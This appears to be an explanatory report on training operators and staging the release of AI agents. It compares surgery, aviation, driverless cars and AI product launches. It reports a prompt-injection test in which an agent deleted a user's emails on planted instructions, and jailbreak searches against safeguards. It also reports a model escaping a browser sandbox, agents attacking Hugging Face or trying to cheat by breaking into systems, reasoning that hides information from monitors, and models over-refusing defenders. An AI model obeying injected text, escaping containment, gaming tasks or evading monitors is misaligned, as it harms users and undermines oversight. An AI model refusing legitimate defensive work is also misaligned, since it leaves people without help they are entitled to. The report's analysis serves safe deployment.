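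The difference of two errors a week is about 100 a year. If training takes two eight-hour days for each of 50 people, it uses 800 hours, enough time to check 4,000 cases. The retailer would spend about eight hours of staff time for each serious error it prevented in the first year. That seems worthwhile to keep customers' money and addresses away from strangers, though the retailer would also have to provide refresher sessions.

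Training prevents far fewer errors once the agent has permission to pay. If operators open only one case in five at random, trained operators stop 16% of all serious errors and untrained ones stop 8%. The number that get through each week is

5 × (1 − 0.16) = 4.2 with training, and

5 × (1 − 0.08) = 4.6 without it.

The same course now prevents only 0.4 errors a week, because operators never see four-fifths of the cases.

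### What training cannot repair

Besides having operators open the riskier cases first, the retailer could use software to block some errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only six more than the checker alone. Human review might help more with refunds than it did in the experiment, because a mistaken refund can look like an ordinary payment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

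Training also can't give operators more time. If the retailer asked ten people to check all 10,000 cases, each case would get 2.4 minutes instead of 12. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe. It did not make the bias more frequent, but there may have been too few cases to detect a change. The retailer shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured at 12 minutes a case will hold at 2.4.

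Some problems lie in the software operators use. If the screen doesn't show the name on the original order, even an excellent operator can't see that it differs from the payee's. Checks also need to happen early enough. Penda considered checking a clinician's decisions only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but found that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was uncomfortable taking them back. Similarly, an operator should see a refund before the agent promises it to the customer.

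Too many warnings are another problem. When Penda set its alert threshold too low, it found that clinicians might begin to ignore the alerts. Operators will tend to do the same if a manager trains them to stop doubtful refunds and then criticises them for falling behind.

The retailer should fix the maximum number of cases per operator before it releases the agent. If ten operators are off sick, it should give the agent fewer cases that week and keep the 12 minutes unchanged.

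## How surgery and aviation fared when training lagged behind release

Surgeons and pilots spend years earning a licence, which the refund agent's operators don't need. Even so, surgeons took up keyhole gallbladder removal around 1990, and pilots began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, without enough training in what was new. In both cases, good records show what training people received, what harm followed and who decided the training was sufficient.

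### Keyhole gallbladder removal

In open gallbladder removal, the surgeon makes a large cut in the abdomen. In the keyhole version, laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the surgeon passes a camera and long instruments through small cuts and works from a video screen. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, say the keyhole version is hard to learn mainly because the surgeon can't feel the tissue directly. The surgeon also sees a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle, and may seriously injure the patient by cutting the main bile duct, which drains the liver, after mistaking it for the small duct leading to the gallbladder.

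The German surgeon Erich Mühe performed the first keyhole gallbladder removal in 1985, and French surgeons followed in 1987. The American College of Surgeons' *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* (2021) traces much of the American enthusiasm to the college's congress in October 1989. Two Nashville surgeons, Eddie Reddick and Douglas Olsen, showed videos of the operation there and announced training courses, which filled quickly. They held the first formal course a few weeks later. In March 1990 an editorial in the *American Journal of Surgery* warned of more catastrophic complications, and even deaths, unless surgeons showed restraint and trained properly. By 1993 at least 80% of gallbladder removals in the United States and Canada were done by keyhole surgery.

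Most early adopters of keyhole surgery learned in courses of one to three days and then operated without structured supervision, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* (2026). A society of keyhole surgeons had said that short courses without supervised hands-on practice were not good enough, but it could only make recommendations. The same review puts the rate of bile-duct injury at under 0.2% for open surgery and 0.5% to 1.5% for keyhole surgery in the early 1990s. A survey of American surgery departments found a rate of 0.6% for keyhole surgery, which Gibbs and Auerbach consider an underestimate.

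Seven patients died after keyhole gallbladder operations in New York State. The state health department responded in June 1992, more than two and a half years after the congress. Its guidelines called for supervised experience and set a minimum of 15 procedures, according to GFMER's *Teaching credentials*, a text on surgical training.

### How quickly surgeons learned

In *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Moore and Bennett (1995) analysed 8,839 operations by 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club. Thirteen of the surgeons caused 15 bile duct injuries. Using a statistical model, they estimated the risk of injury at 1.7% for a surgeon's first case and 0.17% for the fiftieth. A surgeon's experience with the operation was the only factor that significantly predicted an injury.

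About 90% of the injuries occurred in a surgeon's first 30 cases. The other one or two occurred among more than 7,000 later operations, a rate of at most 0.03%, far below the model's estimate of 0.17% for the fiftieth case. The study is good evidence that early cases were more dangerous, but 15 injuries are too few to show reliably how fast the danger fell.

New York's minimum of 15 operations looks low on these figures. If the risk fell by the same proportion with each case, a surgeon starting to work alone after 15 operations would have a risk of about 0.8%, half the risk at the first case but still at least four times the rate for open surgery. Other studies that Gibbs and Auerbach cite put the threshold for proficiency at about 15 to 20 cases, so the state's minimum was defensible, though not cautious.

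A Japanese study in the review compared eight surgeons who performed ten supervised operations with eight who had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. The study was small and the surgeons reported their own complications, but the gap was widest in the first ten operations, where supervision should matter most.

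It is harder to say why injuries became less common across the profession. New York's rules may have helped, but Gibbs and Auerbach say nobody knows how much such guidelines influenced hospitals' decisions about who could operate. Selection may explain part of the learning curve, because surgeons who injured a patient early may have given up the operation, leaving more careful colleagues to reach fifty cases. But surgeons are supposed to start with easier patients, which would make the early risk look smaller than it was.

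Experience was probably the main cause of the early improvement, though it didn't remove the danger. In a Belgian study, the injury rate was 1.3% among surgeons with fewer than 50 cases and 0.35% among those with more, but some surgeons still injured patients after more than 100 cases. Later surgeons made their early attempts under supervision, because by about 2000 trainees had typically performed more than 50 of these operations before they qualified.

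Some hospitals eventually did very well. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy after the learning curve* reports no injuries in 1,674 consecutive keyhole operations at one institution. By the rule of three, the true rate there could still have been as high as 0.18%, about the same as the upper figure for open surgery.

### What waiting would have cost patients

The keyhole operation was also better for most patients. Clinical trials eventually found that it caused less harm overall than open surgery, even when the open surgery used a smaller cut. The Gray Sheet's *Cholecystectomy Mortality Rate in Maryland Drops 33%* reports that the state's death rate after gallbladder removal fell from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992, as surgeons adopted the new method.

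If the new method caused that entire fall, it prevented 28 deaths per 10,000 operations. The rise in bile-duct injuries, from 0.2% to between 0.5% and 1.5%, meant 30 to 130 more injuries per 10,000. The Maryland death rate already includes any patients who died of those injuries. But surgeons may also have begun operating on healthier people once recovery was easier, which would have lowered the death rate regardless of the method.

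If regulators had banned the operation until somebody measured the learning curve, patients would have waited until 1995, and some would probably have died waiting. Requiring supervised practice would have caused a much shorter delay, since the Japanese training programmes took four months. Experienced supervisors were scarce, but a hospital could have started with a few surgeons who assisted one another through their first cases and then supervised their colleagues. The evidence supports an early but smaller release, in which the number of qualified supervisors limits the number of new surgeons.

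### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of a plane that American regulators had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which caused stability problems in certain conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

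The fullest account of the training decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so one party chose the emphasis, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and interviews with Boeing managers. "FAA" in this timeline means the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator.

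| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2011 | Boeing promises Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots can't fly the old and new models interchangeably |
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator |
| July 2014 | Boeing announces that existing 737 pilots won't need simulator training |
| March 2016 | Boeing gives MCAS much more power over the plane |
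| August 2016 | The FAA provisionally accepts training without a simulator |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the plane; passenger flights begin in May |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the plane, after China, the EU and Canada |
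| January 2020 | Boeing recommends simulator training for all MAX pilots |

Pilots who already flew the previous 737 took a computer course that the FAA estimated at about two hours. Boeing didn't tell them MCAS existed. It assumed they would quickly recognise and correct any malfunction, as they would a more familiar fault.

Simulator training would have been expensive and slow. In early 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. Training them all in pairs, in three-hour sessions, would have taken more than ten months with the simulator running 20 hours a day. The committee estimated that Boeing would also have owed Southwest nearly $400 million under the 2011 agreement.

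These costs influenced how Boeing described the plane. An internal email from June 2013 warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. Boeing described it to the FAA as an addition to an existing system. In May 2015 the FAA's training evaluators objected to Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator and listed six systems, not including MCAS, that might require more training. The FAA later decided Boeing had resolved these concerns, but its evaluators didn't learn about the 2016 change to MCAS until after the first crash.

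Boeing's managers told the committee that they had wanted the two models to feel alike for safety reasons, because a pilot might fly both on the same day. That is a reasonable argument for making the planes behave similarly, but it doesn't justify hiding a system that could move the controls by itself. Boeing's conduct towards its customers suggests that cost mattered a great deal. In 2017 its chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one airline out of requiring simulator sessions. He wrote to a colleague that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", referring to any such requirement.

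In September 2020, regulators and flight crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London to review Boeing's proposed training, Good Morning America reported. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again that November. It required new software that compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once for each event, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the plane again.

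### What training could have fixed, and what it couldn't

The Lion Air plane had the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain didn't record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning that they might need them.

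That flight suggests that better training could have saved the plane, although the third pilot had no flying to do and could concentrate on the problem while the other two struggled to control the plane. Even Boeing's test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News.

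Simulator sessions would also have helped only if they included an MCAS failure, and airline instructors couldn't have practised the failure of a system they had never heard of. The simulators had faults too. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports for the simulator near London.

A safer design would have helped even an unprepared crew. In both crashes, MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor. Software that compared the plane's two sensors could have detected the disagreement and not activated. In the refund agent's terms, this would have reduced *r*, the rate of dangerous errors, whereas training could only raise *c*, the share of those errors that people stop. Even if training had raised *c* from 50% to 90% (invented figures), one in ten such failures would still have ended in a crash.

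Training could help more in surgery, because safety depended largely on the surgeon's own skill. An agent that acts by itself is closer to MCAS. The retailer should therefore use its software to block whatever serious errors it can, such as by allowing refunds only to the original card, and train operators for the errors that remain.

### Who judged how much training was enough

In both industries, the people who decided how much training was enough had a strong interest in moving quickly. Some of the surgeons who promoted the keyhole operation also ran the courses. Gibbs and Auerbach attribute the popularity of keyhole surgery largely to market forces, and note that patients generally can't judge a surgeon's competence. A surgeon who waited for supervised practice presumably risked losing patients to one who had taken a weekend course. By the time New York set a minimum for training, short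 courses had become the normal way to learn.

Boeing set its training standard even earlier, in a promise to Southwest made more than five years before the FAA certified the plane. Any later evidence that pilots needed a simulator therefore threatened a sale Boeing had already made. In September 2016 the company gave its technical pilots an award for helping develop the shorter training, so they would have had to be unusually independent to recommend more.

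Surgery had no national body that could require training before surgeons used the new method. Aviation had the FAA, but the FAA relied on Boeing for much of its information. A separate approver is therefore useful only if it learns about changes that the applicant would prefer not to disclose.

A retailer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the supplier promises that the agent needs only an hour of training, and the finance director builds the expected savings into next year's budget. If the operators do badly on a test of catching planted errors, the retailer will be tempted to make the test easier. The head of quality control should therefore set the test and its pass mark before anyone signs the purchase contract. The operators should also get a complete list of what the agent can do without asking them.

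### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

Both histories are famous because they went badly. Cases where a short course was sufficient don't prompt congressional hearings, so we can't use these two to estimate how often early release with little training causes serious harm, but they are better evidence of how it can happen.

Wrong refunds are also much less serious than plane crashes or bile-duct injuries, so the retailer can reasonably accept less training than a hospital should. A supplier can withdraw or repair an agent within hours, while the MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months. This speed helps only if someone notices the fault before the agent has repeated it in hundreds of cases.

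Frequent updates make training harder, however. Surgeons' skills don't transfer automatically, even between similar methods. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) studied American surgeons who removed gallbladders with a robot between 2010 and 2019. It estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the bile-duct injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery, but 87% of the 4,443 surgeons had performed fewer than ten. These surgeons already knew the operation and were using the robot partly to practise with it.

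Surgeons had years to get used to the robot, but a supplier might replace an agent's model every month. An operator who sees a serious error only about every ten weeks may never see one from a given monthly version. Operators also learn almost nothing about how the agent fails from thirty correct refunds, whereas surgeons got useful practice from thirty operations. The retailer should therefore update its planted errors, and have operators practise on them, whenever the agent changes. If 50 operators each practised for an hour a month, this would take 600 hours a year, compared with 800 for the original two-day course. If that is too much, the retailer could accept fewer updates to the agent.

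Licensing is a bigger obstacle. Hospitals can bar a surgeon from an operation, and airlines can keep an untrained pilot out of the cockpit. The retailer can do much the same with its 50 operators. But the supplier of a personal agent with millions of users can't examine them all, and most would skip a long course. It can start people with few permissions and require confirmation before payments, but many will approve those requests without reading them. The supplier therefore has to make such an agent safe enough for untrained users.

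## Releasing in stages

An organisation can introduce an agent the way hospitals could have introduced keyhole surgery, by starting with a few people under supervision. Besides the number of people, it can decide who uses the agent first, which functions to hold back and how many cases the agent may handle. It also decides what evidence it needs before moving to the next stage and what would make it return to an earlier one.

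Restrictions that make a stage safer usually also make it less informative. If the retailer lets the agent give only small refunds, a misdirected payment costs little, but the retailer learns nothing about large ones. If its ten best operators go first, they will probably stop a larger share of errors than the other forty would, so the results may not hold for the whole group.

The rules for moving from one stage to the next matter just as much. If a plan gives an agent to 1,000 customers in March and to everyone in May, the May release will probably go ahead whatever happens in April, because someone would have to object to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI have staged several prominent releases since 2025, and some of the steps depended much more on evidence than others did.

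### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. Anthropic announced a pilot in August 2025 for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The main danger was prompt injection from web pages and emails. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which Claude received an email with instructions to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and deleted them without asking.

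Anthropic ran 123 test cases of this kind. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Both figures are for an optional autonomous mode. Outside that mode, Claude asked the user before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked financial sites and some other categories of site, and looked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

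Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. The pilot's small size limited the total harm, but it also gave attackers little reason to write web pages aimed at Claude. Even a pilot without incidents would therefore have been weak evidence that a large public release would be safe.

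Anthropic said it wanted the attack rate "much closer to zero" before widening access, but it didn't give a number.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Attack success in Anthropic's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% with new safeguards |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with improved safeguards, for the model Opus 4.5 |
| By late August 2026 | Subscribers to any paid plan | 0% to 0.3% with full safeguards, for the newest models |

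The rows don't form a single trend because Anthropic changed the attacks. In November it used an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported that this attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against an older model with the original safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the improved ones. If every user meets attacks equally often, the expected number of successful attacks is about the same for 7,600 users at the lower rate as for the original 1,000 at the higher rate. Max presumably had far more than 7,600 subscribers, so the expected total may well have risen even though each user was safer.

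A later test also makes the November result look too favourable. In 2026 Anthropic switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. The strongest safeguards available in November 2025 barely reduced the success rate of these attacks against Opus 4.5, from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that newer safeguards blocked all of the attacks against Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and all but 0.3% against Fable 5. Those that succeeded were all in low-severity scenarios.

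With general release, Anthropic also let Claude act by default without the user's approval if an automated check judged the action safe. Expanding access and reducing human approval at the same time will make it harder to find the cause if successful attacks become more common.

Each expansion of access followed better test results, so this release depended more on evidence than on a schedule. But outsiders couldn't have predicted what result would be good enough to expand access. In its announcements, Anthropic also reported attacks by testers but not how often pilot users encountered real ones.

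### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to offer to everyone. On 7 April 2026, it gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

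Before giving all its users a model this capable, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. This extra stage was sensible because a weakness in the safeguards would do less harm there.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough.

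Fable 5 was a new model of the same class. Vetted partners received the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers redirected requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 if they concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or if someone seemed to be copying the model's abilities to train a competitor. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8.

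To test the safeguards, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round them. They found none in over 1,000 hours. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, the rule of three means this result is still compatible with one discovery about every 330 hours. A thousand attackers could together put in that many hours in about 20 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first test. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that probably nobody can prevent every jailbreak and that the aim is to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

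Anthropic allowed for some of this uncertainty by making the safeguards stricter than it wanted, so most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Unlike an unnecessary refusal, help with a cyberattack couldn't be corrected later.

Anthropic's reason for choosing 9 June is less clear. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan also notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before. According to 9to5Mac (2026), Anthropic had already said in late May that it would soon release such models to all customers and that it expected many rivals to have them within 6 to 12 months. The tests clearly influenced which functions Anthropic held back. Competition and the listing may have influenced the date, but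 Anthropic never explained what changed between 2 and 9 June.

One part of the rollout followed fixed dates that had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions until 22 June and planned to charge separately for it from the next day, until it had enough computing capacity to include the model again. Customers saw this as a staged rollout too.

Anthropic has kept this division between the two versions, apart from a suspension after the launch. In November it released Fable 5.2 to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security and life-science organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

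### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "Critical" ability in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

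Further tests settled the question by 1 September. Astra escaped from a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, but judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also tested the models on very hard tasks where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems, a setup based on the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests, but Astra never did. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the jailbreak requests, so OpenAI also relied on other safeguards. For users, it added monitoring that could automatically stop suspicious actions whenever Astra used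 tools.

OpenAI released Astra's ordinary and advanced cybersecurity functions separately. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and approved defenders were to get them next through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the testers and would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", meaning that it helped defenders without making misuse too easy. This condition is based on evidence, but nobody outside the company could check whether Astra had met it.

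OpenAI followed a fast schedule for everything else. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies the first organisations as members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. OpenAI didn't say what result in this first group would delay the wider release.

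A few days may be enough to find a fault that crashes the product or sets off the monitors, but not nearly enough to find out whether someone has used Astra to prepare an attack for next month. In July, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had since improved its monitoring, but it also found that Astra's written reasoning, which those monitors read, was less likely than Sol's to reveal incriminating information.

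Astra's test results therefore delayed its release and limited its functions, but how quickly ordinary users got it depended mostly on the schedule. OpenAI later shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

### California's driverless cars

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to move its driverless cars to the next stage. Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, it must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy the cars commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives a minimum of 50,000 miles in each test phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 topics, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

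The mileage alone wouldn't prove much. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a certain kind of crash, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, by the rule of three. Human drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that. The DMV therefore also has to find that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk" before it allows deployment. Covington points out that the rules don't define this term, which leaves much to the DMV's judgement.

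After approval, a company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, such as running the cars on different days of the week, and must provide new mileage and safety evidence to get it. If problems appear, the DMV can limit how many cars the company runs, where they drive, how fast they go and in what weather. This lets it respond to a problem in heavy rain without taking every car off the road.

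An earlier version of these permits allowed the DMV to reverse a stage in 2023. Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023) reports that driverless taxis had gained full access to the city that August. San Francisco had wanted the state to require safety conditions first and expand the service gradually, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023).

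On 2 October, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by the taxi company Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The California DMV (2023) said that Cruise showed its officials a video the next day that ended at the first stop, and that Cruise didn't mention the later movement. The DMV heard about it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

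On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, but let it continue testing with a driver. The car in the accident had been running under the deployment permit. The DMV reasoned that the cars in driverless tests might respond to such an accident just as badly, so it moved Cruise back two stages instead of one. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults before it could get the permits back.

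An organisation can use the same reasoning with an agent. If the refund agent pays the wrong people, it should go back to drafting, where a person has to send every payment. Giving it fewer cases would only slow the errors down.

The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the accident and 11 days after it received the full video. During those three weeks, every other Cruise car on the road could have made the same mistake, so a larger fleet meant a greater risk.

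### How much harm a small stage prevents

The harm from a stage depends on its size and the delay in stopping it. Suppose that in every 2,000 cases the refund agent makes an average of one serious error that operators don't stop. By the rule of three, it has about a 95% chance of making at least one such error in 6,000 cases, and the expected number is three. Handling 6,000 cases takes six weeks at 1,000 cases a week, or about four days at full use. The retailer should expect three errors either way, so it can't learn with less harm just by going slowly.

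The pace does affect how many more errors the agent makes before somebody notices the problem and stops it. If *r* is the error rate, *v* the number of cases a week and *d* the delay in weeks, the expected number of additional errors is

*r* × *v* × *d*.

A customer might wait two weeks before complaining about a missing refund. In that time, the agent would make one more error at 1,000 cases a week, or ten more at full use.

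| Delay before the agent stops | Additional errors at 1,000 cases a week | Additional errors at 10,000 cases a week | Errors that the small stage avoids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 week | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 40 | 36 |

Releasing in stages therefore prevents the most errors when errors take a long time to detect. If the retailer could find and stop a misdirected refund by the next morning, a small stage would prevent less than one error on average.

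A small stage also delays the reduction in serious errors. While the agent handles 1,000 cases a week, staff handle the other 9,000 and make nine serious errors, whereas the agent would make 4.5 in those cases. Over a five-week stage, the retailer would have about 22 more serious errors than if it had gone straight to full use.

It would accept this drawback to limit the harm from a fault that its tests missed. Suppose the true rate of serious errors is one in 100, 20 times worse than expected. The replay tests described earlier underestimated one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 by about the same factor. In two weeks of full use, the agent would make 200 serious errors. In two weeks at 1,000 cases a week, it would make 20 and the staff, handling the rest, would make another 18, so the small stage would prevent 162 serious errors.

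With these figures, a five-week stage is justified if the retailer thinks there is at least a 12% chance of such a fault. If it could detect and stop errors within a day, the chance would have to be about 66%. This calculation treats all serious errors alike and leaves out what operators learn during the stage. It still suggests that a retailer should spend a long time on small stages if it relies on customer complaints to find errors, but rarely if it detects them very quickly.

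The stage also has to last longer than complaints take to arrive. If they take two weeks, a two-week stage will end before the retailer has heard about most of the errors.

### Rules for the refund agent

After the agent passes the paying gate, the retailer could use these rules to increase its cases.

| Cases a week | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | At most three serious errors in the first 3,000 cases, counted two weeks after the last of them | A fourth error returns it to drafting |
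| 3,000 | At most six serious errors in the next 6,000 cases, counted in the same way | A seventh error returns it to drafting |
| 10,000 | No further stage | More than ten errors in a week returns it to 3,000 cases, or to drafting if they share a cause |

The limits of three and six match the retailer's maximum of one serious error in 1,000 cases. An agent that averages one serious error in 2,000 cases has about a 90% chance of passing both stages. An agent that averages one in 500 has about a 15% chance of passing the 3,000-case stage, but less than a 1% chance of passing both. At full use, a good agent that averages five errors a week would exceed ten in a week by chance about once every 17 months, which is probably acceptable to the retailer.

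The retailer has to count the errors that operators stop as well as those that reach customers. Otherwise, an unusually alert group of operators could make a poor agent look ready for more cases. Early on, five operators could check all 1,000 cases a week before the retailer pays out any money, while checking every case at full use would take all 50 operators. These checks would make the small stage safer and let the retailer find errors sooner than if it waited for complaints.

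If the agent makes two serious errors with the same cause, such as opening the wrong order for customers who share a surname, staff should take over those cases that day, without waiting for the count. The agent can handle them again once it passes a test on new cases of that kind.

The head of fraud prevention, who signs at the paying gate, should also sign for each increase. If nobody signs, the agent stays at its current level. The retailer should change only one thing at a time. If it triples the caseload and starts allowing refunds to new cards in the same week, it won't know which change caused any extra errors.

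### How staging goes wrong

The first users may differ from later ones. Anthropic had good reason to exclude people with sensitive set-ups from its browser pilot, but an attack could hurt those people most after general release. The retailer can avoid much of this problem by choosing its 1,000 cases a week at random. A manager will be tempted to pick easy cases, such as orders with a single parcel, which would make the agent look better than it is. Random selection won't help with seasonal changes, though.

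Unauthorised users can also gain access to a restricted release. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They kept using it regularly, though not for hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Fifty organisations can have many thousands of employees and contractors, so the developer has to control which people have access as well as which organisations.

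When the agent is useful for defence, waiting for access may leave people outside the first group worse off. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the forum group got Mythos Preview before the US government's cybersecurity agency did. By June, about 200 organisations had access or were due to get it, though Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Developers' safeguards also hindered defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many had trouble with models refusing their requests.

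Anthropic defends its choice of partners on the grounds that many others rely on their software. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used program, the repair also protects people who never had the model. This is a good argument for starting with those partners, but a repair protects people only once somebody installs it. Anthropic's early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company said that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

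OpenAI has tried to help some of the organisations that might otherwise wait longest. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use, along with technical help and access to Daybreak. A small utility may need the technical help more than it needs the model, since it may have nobody to act on what the model finds.

A release can also move to the next stage by default. OpenAI told its paying customers to expect Astra within days, before the first organisations had used it for long. After such an announcement, a company can't wait for better evidence without disappointing customers. It could announce the conditions for the next stage instead of the date, though its sales staff would probably dislike that.

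All of these rules depend on the developer being able to withdraw the agent. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A developer can still test an open model in stages on its own servers, but it has to finish before publishing the weights.

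## Releasing before the evidence is complete, with follow-up owed

The retailer's stages begin only after the agent has passed its gates. An organisation can also release an agent before all the testing or training is done, and be obliged to finish it later. The retailer might let the agent pay refunds after 1,000 clean test cases instead of 3,000, with ten trained operators instead of 50. It would then have to complete the remaining cases and training by 1 March.

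### The case for starting early

Developers call this approach iterative deployment. Sam Altman argued for it in a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He accepted that AI carries real risks, some hard even to imagine, but thought the only way to deal with them was to "ship product and learn".

The best argument for early release is that some faults appear only in use. At the Penda clinics, for example, the AI's warnings came too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after seeing the patient. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the AI's medical advice.

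Delay also withholds benefits, as it would have done for gallbladder patients if surgeons had put off the keyhole operation.

Advocates add that society adapts better to a series of small steps than to one large one. Schools, courts and security teams can much more easily prepare for a system they have seen than for one they have only read about. This is a good argument for small steps, but it supports early release only if the developer then gives people time to respond. A company that releases a weak model in March and uses what it learns to release a much stronger one in May has given people only about two months to adapt.

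### OpenAI's long-running model

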